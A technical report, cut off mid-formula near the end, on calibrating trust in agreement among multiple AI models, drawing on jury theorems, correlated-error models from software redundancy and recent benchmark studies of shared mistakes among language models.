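# Calibrating trust in multi-model consensus on questions that later resolve

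## What is being proposed, and the terms it needs

Multi-model consensus is the answer that most AI models in a group give when each works on the same question separately. This report is about what to believe when there is no answer key to check the consensus against.

Suppose a foundation must decide this year whether to fund a project against the common cold. It asks five models, from five companies, how likely it is that the rate of respiratory infections in the United States will halve by 2040. The answers are 6%, 7%, 7%, 8% and 9%, which all imply that the goal will very probably not be met. No virologist can confirm this, because the outcome depends on vaccines that do not exist yet and on whether people would use them.

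The five models are invented, but Scott Alexander put the same question to two real systems in 2026 and reported the answers in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. FutureSearch's system, which leads a language model through a long research process, gave 7% after five minutes, for $8. One from a rival company, Preseen, gave 8.8%. A human superforecaster (someone with a record of unusually accurate predictions) said 5 to 10%, depending on how one reads the wording. The FutureSearch answer included a warning that the US has no routine population-wide count of colds, so the question may not be settled even in 2040.

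### The proposal

One way to assess a claim that several models agree on, without checking the claim itself, is to measure how often such agreement has been right on other questions that have since resolved. The proposal has three steps.

1. Put many questions that will resolve to the same group of models. Record every answer, and how many models agree, before anyone knows the truth.
2. When the truth arrives, count how often the consensus was right at each level of agreement: when all five models agreed, when four did, and so on down.
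3. Apply that rate to claims that will not resolve. If unanimous answers turned out right nine times in ten, give a unanimous answer to an uncheckable question a probability of 90%.

A *resolved question* is one whose true answer a stated procedure has revealed. A *never-resolving question* is one whose answer no procedure will reveal to the people who must act on it. By that definition, the cold question never resolves for the foundation, whatever the statistics show in 2040.

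This idea predates the current models. In *Project ideas*, Lukas Finnveden (2024) suggested finding methods of inquiry that work where the truth is available, then applying them where it is not. In a 2024 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Carl Shulman described a fuller version, in which researchers would write down rules of good reasoning, such as fixing a hypothesis before looking at the data, and measure how each rule affects AI performance on questions with knowable answers. They would keep a small set of simple rules, because a large enough set could encode the answers, and have AIs follow those rules on harder topics, including philosophy.

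Shulman also argued that if political parties, countries and religious groups each train their own AI to predict the world accurately, and the AIs all give the same answer, a bystander who cannot check that answer has a reason to believe it. In the same way, the acceptance of plate tectonics by geologists of every religion is some evidence for it. Finnveden made a similar suggestion in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024). The argument works well against the worry that somebody rigged the answer, because rivals would have had to rig it the same way. It works less well against honest mistakes that the models share, perhaps because they learned from much the same text. Step two is meant to account for these, because its count will include any mistakes the models share on resolved questions.

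Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UQ*, came close to trying the whole proposal. They selected 500 unsolved questions from about three million unanswered ones on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Each of the 500 had gone unanswered for at least two years. Because there were no known answers to grade against, the researchers had AI models judge candidate answers and combined the judgements by majority or unanimous vote. They first tested this voting on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert-written questions with known answers, and on 30 Stack Exchange questions that met the same selection criteria but did have answers. They were more cautious than the proposal in that they used the votes to reject bad answers and left the final verdict on the rest to human experts, whereas step three ends without a human expert.

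### Where resolved questions come from

Forecasting is the most plentiful source of questions that later resolve. "Will there be a financial crisis in China in 2017?", for example, was a question on Metaculus, a website where people post probabilities for future events, and it could be answered by the end of that year. *Kairosis* (2024), a study of how to combine forecasts, used 650 Metaculus questions that had stayed open for 145 days on average, so a typical wait is about five months. Supply is less of a problem than it was. ForecastBench, a running test for AI forecasters, issues about 500 questions every two weeks. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models write the questions and later look up the outcomes. Earlier automated question sets were narrow because they relied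 on recurring data such as weather and share prices.

Experiments that are still running, or whose results are still undisclosed, are closer to the questions scientists care about. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) is a collection of experiments in chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine. Each outcome stays hidden until the model has committed to a prediction. The prediction can be scored immediately if the result already exists. Otherwise, scoring has to wait until the experiment ends, which can take a day for a laboratory measurement and years for a clinical trial.

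Hard problems that a machine can grade resolve fastest. Each answer on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students, is a whole number that a computer can instantly compare with the key. A computer can also run a program against a set of tests in seconds. Lean is software that checks each step of a formally written proof, and Nie and colleagues describe it as a stronger check than AI votes in the fields where it applies.

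Forecasters can avoid waiting for questions to resolve by using a *backtest*, which tests models on events that have already happened and withholds later information from them. That information may still reach them. *SciPredict* (2026), a test built on experiments published after March 2025, bars models from searching the web because a model that found the original paper could look up the result instead of predicting it. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) is also a backtest, and its appendix describes a stricter version in which researchers would timestamp the model weights, prompts, inputs and forecasts before collecting the target papers, and later score the frozen forecasts under rules announced in advance. Step one of the proposal should aim for this standard, though it would mean waiting for results again.

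### Panels, consensus and agreement

A *panel* is a set of different AI models that each answer the same question separately. The *consensus answer* is the one that the largest group of panel members gives, and the *agreement level* is the share of the panel in that group. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) formalizes this with a rule that decides which answers count as the same, so that "1/2" and "0.5" match. If three of four models write one half in some form and the fourth writes 3, the consensus answer is one half and the agreement level is 3/4. For computer programs, Liu instead counts two as agreeing if they produce identical outputs on the same inputs, even if their code differs.

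Consensus and agreement are defined differently for probabilities, since five models will rarely give exactly the same number. The consensus forecast is the mean or median, and agreement is how close together the probabilities are. *Kairosis* measures agreement by the standard deviation, which averaged 0.181 across its questions. The standard deviation of the five forecasts about colds is only about 0.01, partly because forecasts near 0 or 1 have little room to spread. A tight cluster at 7% is therefore weaker evidence of agreement than an equally tight one at 50%.

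*Self-consistency* is agreement among repeated samples from one model. It can look just like panel agreement, but a model with a fixed misconception may repeat it in every sample. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, built both kinds of group for 202 resolved Metaculus questions, one with models from three companies and the other with copies of a single model. The study also let models read one another's forecasts before revising their own. Here, only forecasts made before that exchange count as a panel's, since afterwards the models may agree only because one persuaded the others.

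### Calibration and the Brier score

*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. About 80% of the claims a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 80% turn out true. The usual check is to group answers by stated confidence and count how many in each group were right. In *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026), one model was overconfident. It gave some answers a probability between 80% and 90%, but only about 65% of them were right.

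The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives four events probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, and only the first two happen. The squared differences are 0.01, 0.09, 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.075. Someone who says 0.5 every time scores 0.25 whatever happens. If the first event had not happened either, its squared difference would have been 0.81, and that one confident mistake would have raised the forecaster's score to 0.275, worse than saying 0.5 every time.

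If an event's true chance is q and the forecaster states p, the expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is zero only when p equals q, so forecasters do best by reporting their honest estimate without exaggerating or hedging. Scores with this property are called *proper scoring rules*, and *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) notes that they reward well-calibrated forecasts. The forecaster can't affect the second term, which is largest when q is 0.5 and close to zero when q is near 0 or 1, so a Brier score means little unless we know how hard the questions were. ForecastBench adjusts for this by estimating each question's difficulty. Where a prediction market exists, it uses the squared error of the market price as the estimate.

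### Accuracy, sorting and calibration

People who call a panel "reliable" may mean any of three things, and a panel can have one without the others. *Accuracy* is how often the consensus answer is right overall. *Sorting* is how well the agreement level separates right answers from wrong ones. *Calibration* is whether the probability someone assigns to the consensus matches how often it is right.

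In a hypothetical example, two panels of five models each answer 100 questions. In each panel, all five models agree on 50 questions and only three agree on the other 50. Both panels are right 60 times. Panel A is right on 30 unanimous questions and 30 split ones, while Panel B is right on 48 unanimous questions and 12 split ones. The table shows what happens when a user takes the agreement level as the probability that an answer is right (100% for five out of five, 60% for three out of five), and when the user takes the measured success rate at that level instead.

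| Panel | Probability attached | Accuracy | Sorting | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agreement level: 100% or 60% | 60% | None | No | 0.32 |
| A | Measured rate: 60% for both | 60% | None | Yes | 0.24 |
| B | Agreement level: 100% or 60% | 60% | Strong | No | 0.18 |
| B | Measured rate: 96% or 24% | 60% | Strong | Yes | 0.11 |

Measuring the rate, as step two does, fixes calibration for both panels but doesn't improve Panel A's sorting. Panel A's user gets a calibrated 60% confidence on every answer, with no way to tell which answers to act on. *SciPredict* likewise argues that a model that is right 60% of the time but can't distinguish its good predictions from its bad ones is of little use to a scientist choosing which experiment to run.

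A common measure of sorting is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher agreement level than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Panel A scores 0.5, the same as guessing, and Panel B scores 0.875. Terms vary between papers. Liu, for example, separates how accurate consensus is from how well agreement predicts correctness, but calls the second "calibration", which in this report means only the match between probabilities and frequencies.

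### What the evidence has to answer

The first step is to count how often consensus is right at each level of agreement and for each kind of resolved question. This requires enough questions and some care to avoid leaked answers.

The other is whether the rate *transfers*, meaning that reliability measured on one set of questions holds on others, especially harder ones. Alexander (2026) asks this about forecasting in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. A system with a good record on questions like "Will the Democrats win the next election?" may do worse at estimating how a Democratic win would change the chance of a stock market crash, and worse still at judging whether the win would *cause* the crash. The causal question never resolves, because we can observe what follows only one of the two election results.

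FutureSearch put the chance of a US–China treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres, at 1%, and Preseen put it at 2.2%. Alexander, whose movement was putting its money and effort into such a treaty, did not accept the figures. He decided that the question lay outside what these systems are probably good at, though he admitted that this was "a bad look". He may have judged soundly that the systems' skill does not transfer to this kind of question, but someone might say the same of any forecast they disliked. We cannot tell which from the systems' record, because it is built on elections and wars within the next year.

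## What probability theory predicts about agreement

In 1785 the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet worked out when a majority of jurors deserves more trust than a single juror. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and every juror has the same chance of being right, which is above one half. Suppose also that the jurors' errors are *independent*, meaning that one juror's mistake makes another's neither more nor less likely. Then the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the jury grows, a result known as Condorcet's jury theorem. If each juror is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time in a jury of three, 84% in a jury of five and 92% in a jury of eleven.

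Unanimity is stronger evidence than a bare majority. If the models are independent and each is right with probability p, each vote for an answer multiplies its odds by p/(1 − p), which is 7/3 when p is 70%. If both answers started out equally likely, five votes for one of them bring its odds to about 69 to 1, a probability of 98.6%. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives the general formula, in which a unanimous panel of K such models is right with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^K). That probability is 88% for five models that are each right 60% of the time and 99.998% for five that are each right 90% of the time.

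The probability that a claim is true still depends on how likely it was before the models voted. If that initial probability was 1%, and each model is right 70% of the time whichever answer is true, five votes for the claim would raise it to 41%.

If models make mistakes independently, unanimity is even stronger evidence on questions with more than two possible answers, because models that are wrong will often choose different wrong answers. Suppose there are five possible answers, and each model picks the right one 40% of the time and each wrong one 15% of the time. Each model is wrong more often than not, but when five of them agree, they are right 97% of the time.

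Independent models should also disagree often. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that among twenty independent models that are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost never wrong, yet at least two models dissent on about 61% of questions. Five independent models that are each right 70% of the time would all agree on only 17% of two-answer questions. If a real panel agrees much more often than that, either some questions are much easier than others or the models are not independent.

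### Questions that are hard for everyone

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that jurors who never talk to each other may still not be independent, because they may have heard the same lying witness. Overlapping training text can mislead several AI models in the same way.

Even a small chance of a shared flaw makes unanimous agreement much less reliable. Suppose that on one question in 100, a shared flaw leads every model to the same wrong answer. On the rest, the models are independent and right 70% of the time. A unanimous panel of five is then right 93% of the time, compared with 98.6% without the flaw. For ten models the figure is 74%, and for twenty it is 7%. Twenty such independent models would all be right less than once in a thousand questions, so when twenty do agree, the shared flaw is the more likely explanation. Sasahara and colleagues cite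 earlier work on this effect, known as the "paradox of unanimity", and experiments in which people often treated correlated signals as independent.

Shared failures are usually less absolute than that, and software engineers were among the first to model them. In the 1980s they hoped to make critical programs, such as flight controls, more reliable by having several teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, gave each input x a difficulty θ(x), the share of independently written programs that would fail on it. Two programs picked at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives:

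P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the value expected under independence. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. They illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally common, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails together 26% of the time instead of 25%.

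When failures are rare, variance in difficulty matters far more than that one-point difference suggests. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical populations, the average program fails on two inputs in 10,000, and all the failures occur on about 1% of inputs. If failures were independent, a vote among five programs would fail less than once in a billion inputs. With the uneven difficulty, it takes seventeen programs to reach that failure rate.

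Voting raises the failure rate on inputs where more than half of programs fail. If 60% of programs fail on an input, the majority fails 65% of the time in a panel of three and 68% in a panel of five. As the panel grows, its overall failure rate approaches the share of inputs on which more than half of all programs fail, plus half the share on which exactly half fail. Political theorists have a similar result for voters, which Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) summarise as "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups". *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports the same for repeated samples of one AI model. As the number of samples grows, the accuracy of a vote among them approaches the share of questions on which the right answer is the model's most common one.

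Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies in practice. Knight and Leveson supplied some in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked students at two American universities to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Knight and Leveson ran the 27 finished programs on the same million random test cases and counted a program as failing a case if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a heavily tested reference version.

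The programs were very reliable: six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, whereas their individual failure rates imply about 126 such cases if failures were independent. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. Some of the shared faults were errors of reasoning that anyone might make. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false when numerical precision is limited. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle at the middle one is 180 degrees. When Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the task had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

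The experiment used one small program, written mostly by people with less than a year of work experience, and Knight and Leveson were careful not to generalise to all software. Their result is still good evidence that people who work separately don't necessarily make independent errors.

The *effective panel size* is the number of independent models that a panel of dependent models is equivalent to. It equals N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Liu recorded whether each model was right or wrong on each question, then correlated these records for every pair of models. The average correlation was 0.47 for models from different companies and 0.68 for repeated samples of one model. At 0.47, four models are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and adding more models cannot raise this above about 2.1.

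The effect also appears in forecasts of quantities. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (Dudley and Eisenberg, 2026) calculated an average correlation of about 0.60 between the errors (forecast minus actual count) of models that forecast US COVID-19 cases. At that correlation, 28 forecasts are equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones. The paper also reports that an official ensemble of 28 models was only 1% more accurate than its best member.

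### Liu's model of shared mistakes

Eckhardt and Lee counted two programs as failing together even if their wrong outputs differed. This definition is too coarse for a panel of AI models, because users can see that something is wrong when four models give different wrong answers, whereas four identical wrong answers look certain. Liu's model covers both how often models are wrong together and how often their wrong answers match.

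It starts by giving each question a latent difficulty, in the form of a number p, the chance that any one model answers it correctly. Liu draws p from a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1:

p ~ Beta(ak, (1 − a)k), with k = 1/ρ − 1

Here *a* is the models' average accuracy, and *ρ* is Liu's measure of error correlation. When *ρ* is near 0, *p* is close to *a* on every question, which is Condorcet's independent case. When *ρ* is near 1, *p* is close to 0 or 1 on almost every question, so the models succeed or fail together.

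Given p, the models answer independently. A model that answers incorrectly gives the question's one shared wrong answer with probability s, and otherwise gives a wrong answer that no other model gives. Two models that are both wrong therefore give the same answer with probability s², which is 64% when s is 0.8.

The *shared-error floor* is the share of questions on which the whole panel agrees on one wrong answer. For this to happen, all M models must be wrong and all must give the shared answer. For a given p, that has probability (1 − p)^M × s^M. Averaging over the Beta distribution gives a closed form:

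floor = s^M × [(1 − a)k / k] × [((1 − a)k + 1) / (k + 1)] × … × [((1 − a)k + M − 1) / (k + M − 1)]

Each bracket is the chance that the next model is wrong, given that all the earlier ones were. With an accuracy of 0.9 and a correlation of 0.2, k is 4, and the first three brackets are 10%, 28% and 40%. The first model is rarely wrong, but an error suggests that the question is hard, which makes the next model more likely to be wrong too.

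Liu derives consensus accuracy similarly, by adding up the probabilities of each number of correct models that would make the consensus correct. The consensus counts as correct if at least one model is correct and the shared wrong answer has no more votes than the correct one. Ties therefore go to the correct answer, which cannot be guaranteed in a real panel.

### How well it fits

Liu tested the formulas on seven benchmarks with a panel of four models: Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5.

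| Benchmark | Questions | Consensus accuracy, observed | Predicted | Shared-error floor, observed | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School arithmetic | 0.973 | 0.975 | 0.014 | 0.010 |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 0.956 | 0.959 | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad mathematics | 0.734 | 0.759 | 0.040 | 0.022 |
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 0.700 | 0.756 | 0.000 | 0.011 |
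| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 0.433 | 0.531 | 0.000 | 0.016 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 0.369 | 0.381 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| MMLU-Pro | Broad knowledge, ten options | 0.458 | 0.461 | 0.143 | 0.155 |

The average error is 0.028 for consensus accuracy and 0.009 for the floor. Liu had to allow several shared wrong answers per question, each with its own measured probability, to get this close. With only one shared wrong answer per question, the average errors are 0.055 and 0.046, mainly because the formula predicts a floor of 0.411 on MMLU-Pro.

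Liu calls the law "parameter-free" because nothing in it is tuned to match the consensus results. But a, ρ and the probabilities of the shared wrong answers come from the same graded answers as the consensus results. The close fit shows that a few statistics describe a panel's answers well. Predicting the panel's behaviour on new kinds of question is a harder test, which Liu partly attempted by holding out one benchmark at a time. The predicted accuracy is slightly too high on all seven benchmarks, as one would expect from a rule that resolves every tie in favour of the right answer.

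The zero floors on AIME are weak evidence because the four models were unanimous on only 16 of the 60 problems. They were right on all 16, but a panel whose unanimous answers were wrong 17% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 16 right.

A bigger problem is that the models did much worse than they should have. NVIDIA's *moonshotai kimi k2 5*, a page of benchmark scores, lists Kimi K2.5 at 87.6% on the same set of GPQA questions, 87.1% on MMLU-Pro and 96.1% on AIME 2025. DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 82.4%, 85.0% and 93.1% on the same three benchmarks. Liu's panel, which includes both models, scored only 36.9%, 45.8% and 43.3%.

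The decoding settings may explain part of the gap. The published scores come from the models' "thinking" modes, in which they reason at length before answering. According to DeepInfra, the GPQA and AIME runs allowed up to 96,000 tokens (word fragments) of output. Liu reports the panel's sampling temperature but not an output limit or reasoning mode. A tight limit would particularly hurt DeepSeek-V3.2, which typically needs longer outputs than its leading competitors, according to its developers' report, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). If the panel's reasoning was cut off or missing, that could well account for the low AIME scores.

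It can't easily explain the MMLU-Pro result, where at least one of Qwen3-235B's twelve attempts was marked right on only 48.9% of questions. Twelve random guesses among ten options would include the right answer 72% of the time, so something probably went wrong with the prompts or the grading. Liu describes grading multiple-choice answers by their letters, but the GPQA answers in the paper's appendix are free text, and the printed prompt has a slot for the problem but not for the options.

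The appendix also covers the six GPQA questions on which all four models agreed on a "wrong" answer. Liu found that two of the answers were right but in a different format from the key, and counted the other four as real errors. Three of those four may not be real errors either. In one, the models gave an energy per mole where the key had the same quantity per gram. In another, they named the hydrogen line that astronomers use to trace cold atomic gas, where the key named the gas. In a third, they identified the right product but left out details of its three-dimensional structure. The fourth is plainly a shared mistake, since all four models calculated 2,500 revolutions of a particle instead of 3,536.

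The formula can still fit, whatever caused the errors, because it uses only the graded answers. But a grading fault affects every model on the same questions, so it looks the same in the data as a shared misconception. The floors of 0.030 and 0.143 are therefore poor estimates of how often capable models share a mistake. The 0.143 floor is also too high for models performing at their published accuracy, because if one panel member is right on 87.1% of questions, the whole panel can't be wrong on more than 12.9%. Grading faults are less of a concern for the GSM8K and MATH-500 figures, where the consensus was right more than 95% of the time.

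### What the same unanimity means on easy and hard questions

Liu's model is still useful for working out what follows from a given accuracy, correlation and s. The table applies it, with hypothetical numbers, to three models that give the same answer. In this example, each question has one shared wrong answer, and other wrong answers never match by chance.

| Questions | Accuracy | Error correlation | s | All three right | All three give the same wrong answer | Unanimous answer is right |
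|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 77.3% | 0.2% | 99.7% |
| Hard | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 22.4% | 21.3% | 51% |
| Hard, scattered mistakes | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 22.4% | 0.3% | 98.5% |
| Hard, uncorrelated errors | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 | 6.4% | 11.1% | 37% |

On the easy questions, the chance that all three models are wrong is 0.10 × 0.28 × 0.40, or 1.1%. In 0.6³, or 22%, of those cases, all three give the same wrong answer, so this happens on 0.2% of easy questions. On the hard questions, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.60 × 0.80 × 0.87, or 42%, and their answers match in 0.8³, or 51%, of those cases. The user sees three identical answers either way, but those answers are almost certainly right on the easy questions and have close to a 50% chance of being right on the hard ones.

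The third row shows that low accuracy alone doesn't make unanimous answers unreliable. If the models' mistakes are scattered across different wrong answers, a unanimous answer to a hard question is still right 98.5% of the time. The last row is more surprising, because removing the correlation makes unanimity less reliable. Correlation makes a panel behave more like a single model. This hurts reliability when the models are usually right, because a panel of good independent models would be better than any one of them. But when most models are wrong and tend to make the same mistake, a unanimous answer from independent models is more likely to be that mistake than a single model's answer is, and correlation reduces this effect.

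On an even mixture of the easy and hard questions in the first two rows, unanimous answers would be right 82% of the time. That figure is far too low for the easy questions alone and far too high for the hard ones.

A unanimous answer to a hard question could also be right less than 51% of the time, because s may vary between questions. Liu uses the same s for every question, which is similar to the assumption Eckhardt and Lee rejected, that all questions are equally difficult. Suppose that on 80% of the hard questions every wrong model gives the shared wrong answer, and on the other 20% none does. The average s is still 0.8, but a unanimous answer is right only 40% of the time. This kind of variation is one possible reason why the observed floor on OlympiadBench is 0.040, while Liu's formula predicts 0.022.

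## How often models agree on a wrong answer when an answer key exists

Grading problems make Liu's four-model panel a poor guide to how often models share a mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used far more data in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They collected multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the other, HELM, run by Stanford University. For every pair of models, they calculated the *same-wrong-answer rate*, which is how often the two models gave the same answer when both were wrong.

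| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Average same-wrong-answer rate | Rate if wrong answers were random | Pairs above the random rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 97.5% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 0.42 | 0.127 | 100% |

The random rate is lower on Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options, while those on HELM have four.

More accurate models more often give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. In Kim and colleagues' regression, the predicted rate is 0.60 for two HELM models of average accuracy and about 0.74 for two that are each one standard deviation more accurate. Coming from the same company adds only 0.02 on HELM and 0.07 on Hugging Face, so choosing models from different companies does little to prevent shared errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same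 wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed.

The chance that an agreed answer is wrong depends on how often both models fail as well as on the same-wrong-answer rate. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time and have an error correlation of 0.5. Both are then right on 72% of questions and both wrong on 12%. At a same-wrong-answer rate of 0.60, they agree on a wrong answer on 7.2% of questions, so 91% of their agreed answers are right. At the random rate of 0.33, 95% of their agreed answers would be right.

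### Voting without a checker

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested whether voting makes answers more accurate when no software can check them. They asked five open models yes/no or true/false questions and drew 25 answers per question from each. The questions came from BoolQ (factual questions), Com2Sense (common sense), Humanity's Last Exam, and a new set of forecasting questions about events after the models' training data ended. The table gives the accuracy of a single answer, then that of a majority vote among one model's 25 answers.

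| Model | BoolQ (100 questions) | Com2Sense (100) | Humanity's Last Exam (35) | Forecasts (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 61% → 61% | not reported | 27% → 29% | 53% → 54% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 74% → 80% | 63% → 39% | 10% → 12% | 50% → 49% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 80% → 80% | 65% → 41% | 12% → 9% | 49% → 45% |
| Qwen3-32B | 75% → 77% | 52% → 28% | 28% → 25% | 50% → 50% |
| Qwen3-235B | 70% → 70% | 76% → 77% | 21% → 20% | 52% → 52% |

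They also pooled all 125 answers from the five models and tried four alternatives to a plain majority vote: taking the most confident answer, weighting votes by stated confidence, weighting them by predicted popularity, and the "surprisingly popular" rule described below. No method consistently beat a single answer.

The forecasting result is weaker evidence against voting than it looks. The models had no skill on these questions, since each was right about half the time, and Condorcet's theorem predicts no gain from voting at that accuracy. With 100 questions, the margin of error is also about ten points either way. The result does show that small models without access to news cannot gain forecasting skill by voting.

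The drops in accuracy on Com2Sense seem more likely to come from a scoring error than a real effect. For voting to cut GPT-oss-20B's accuracy from 63% to 39%, on the questions where its majority answer was wrong, an average of at least 39% of its samples must have been right. Votes that close should often flip in a second round of sampling. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues ran a second round at a different setting, and the majority answer changed in only 1.5% of Com2Sense cases.

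### The surprisingly popular rule

Drazen Prelec and colleagues published this rule in 2017 to correct for misconceptions that most voters share. Each voter gives an answer and predicts how many of the others will give it. The rule picks the answer that gets more votes than the voters predicted.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues explain the rule with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Suppose 80% of people wrongly say yes and expect 95% of everyone to say so. The other 20% know that the capital is Harrisburg, but they also know that many people get this wrong, so they expect 80% to say yes. The average prediction for "yes" is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92%, but only 80% say it. "No" gets 20% of the votes against a predicted 8%, so the rule correctly picks "no".

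The rule depends on a minority who know the answer and know that most others do not. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues looked for such a minority by asking the models what percentage of language models would answer yes. The models predicted the vote well, and much better than their confidence predicted whether they were right, but there was no sign of an informed minority. On the questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the opposite of the rule's answer was right 80% of the time. An appendix reports large gains from the rule on this set, but the paper's results for single models, between 8% and 29%, are close to those of a plain vote. On BoolQ the rule did about as well as voting. Counting missing predictions as 50% may have weakened the test, because the rule picks the majority answer when the average prediction is 50%.

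### Agreement on guesses and estimates

Models can agree even when a question has no correct answer. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed models 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. Some pairs of models reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected from each model's overall preference for certain letters. The models must therefore have been reacting to something in the strings. Perhaps they chose a letter they saw there, since about three-quarters of such strings contain a capital A, B, C or D. Models that know nothing about a question may therefore still agree more often than independent guessers would.

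Errors are more likely to cancel out in numerical estimates, because one model can be too high while another is too low. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested this on 529 Fermi problems, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate roughly. The researchers collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open models and measured each error in powers of ten. They then split the error into a part that a model repeats every time it answers the question and a part that varies from sample to sample, which is the only part that averaging can remove.

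For the median model, the repeated part of the error made up 91% of the variance. Averaging thirty answers reduced the error by 1.7%, compared with the 74–79% reduction expected if the answers had been unbiased on each question. Mixing models helped somewhat more. Across 4,928 mixtures of two to five models, the typical mixture had 6% less error than its members' own averages, but none significantly beat the most accurate model on its own. All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with the crossover at about two million, but this shared pattern explained only 17% of the repeated error.

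Fortuna and Bertalanič also let copies of a model read one another's answers and revise their own. After two rounds, the spread of answers had shrunk by 93%, but the repeated error was essentially unchanged. A user who saw only the final answers would have seen near-perfect agreement on estimates about as wrong as before. The models were small and had their reasoning modes switched off, so stronger models may well have a smaller repeated error.

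### Shared weaknesses or hard questions?

In Kim and colleagues' random baseline, every wrong option is equally likely. If instead 70% of wrong answers to a question go to one option, 20% to another and 10% to the third, two models that choose independently at those rates will give the same answer 54% of the time when both are wrong (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01). That is not far from the 60% on HELM.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed both leaderboards with this in mind. One of them, Nikhil Garg, was also an author of the original study. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing, in which the probability that model j is right on item i is

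P(right) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the item is, aᵢ is how strongly ability matters for it, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Jo and colleagues treated each answer option as a separate item, so the easiness term also captures how tempting each wrong option is. They subtracted the predicted probabilities from the actual results and measured how the differences correlated between models. On HELM, most of the correlation between models disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative.

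This could mean that HELM's models have little in common except that the same questions are hard for them. But Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, and a misconception that every model shares looks exactly like a hard question. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, those models appeared unrelated, but the correlation came back as they added other companies' models. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible description of the questions can explain away any pattern of shared errors, and concluded that the HELM data cannot settle the matter. On Hugging Face, whose models are more varied, a richer version of the analysis found clusters that matched who had built the models. They took this as evidence of some real dependence.

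For someone deciding whether to believe a panel, the unadjusted figures matter more. If five models all choose the same plausible wrong answer, they mislead the user just as badly whether the cause is their training or the question. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's data, errors by copies of the same model were almost uncorrelated after adjusting for the question, yet averaging thirty copies still brought almost no benefit.

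The adjustment is more useful for choosing a panel. If the questions cause most of the overlap, recruiting models from more companies will not help much. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for pairs of models that fail more independently. They had no records of how the models were made, so they inferred similarity from the models' writing. They gave 38 models 100 open-ended prompts, collected about 50 responses to each, and compared the responses by file compression:

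distance(x, y) = [C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

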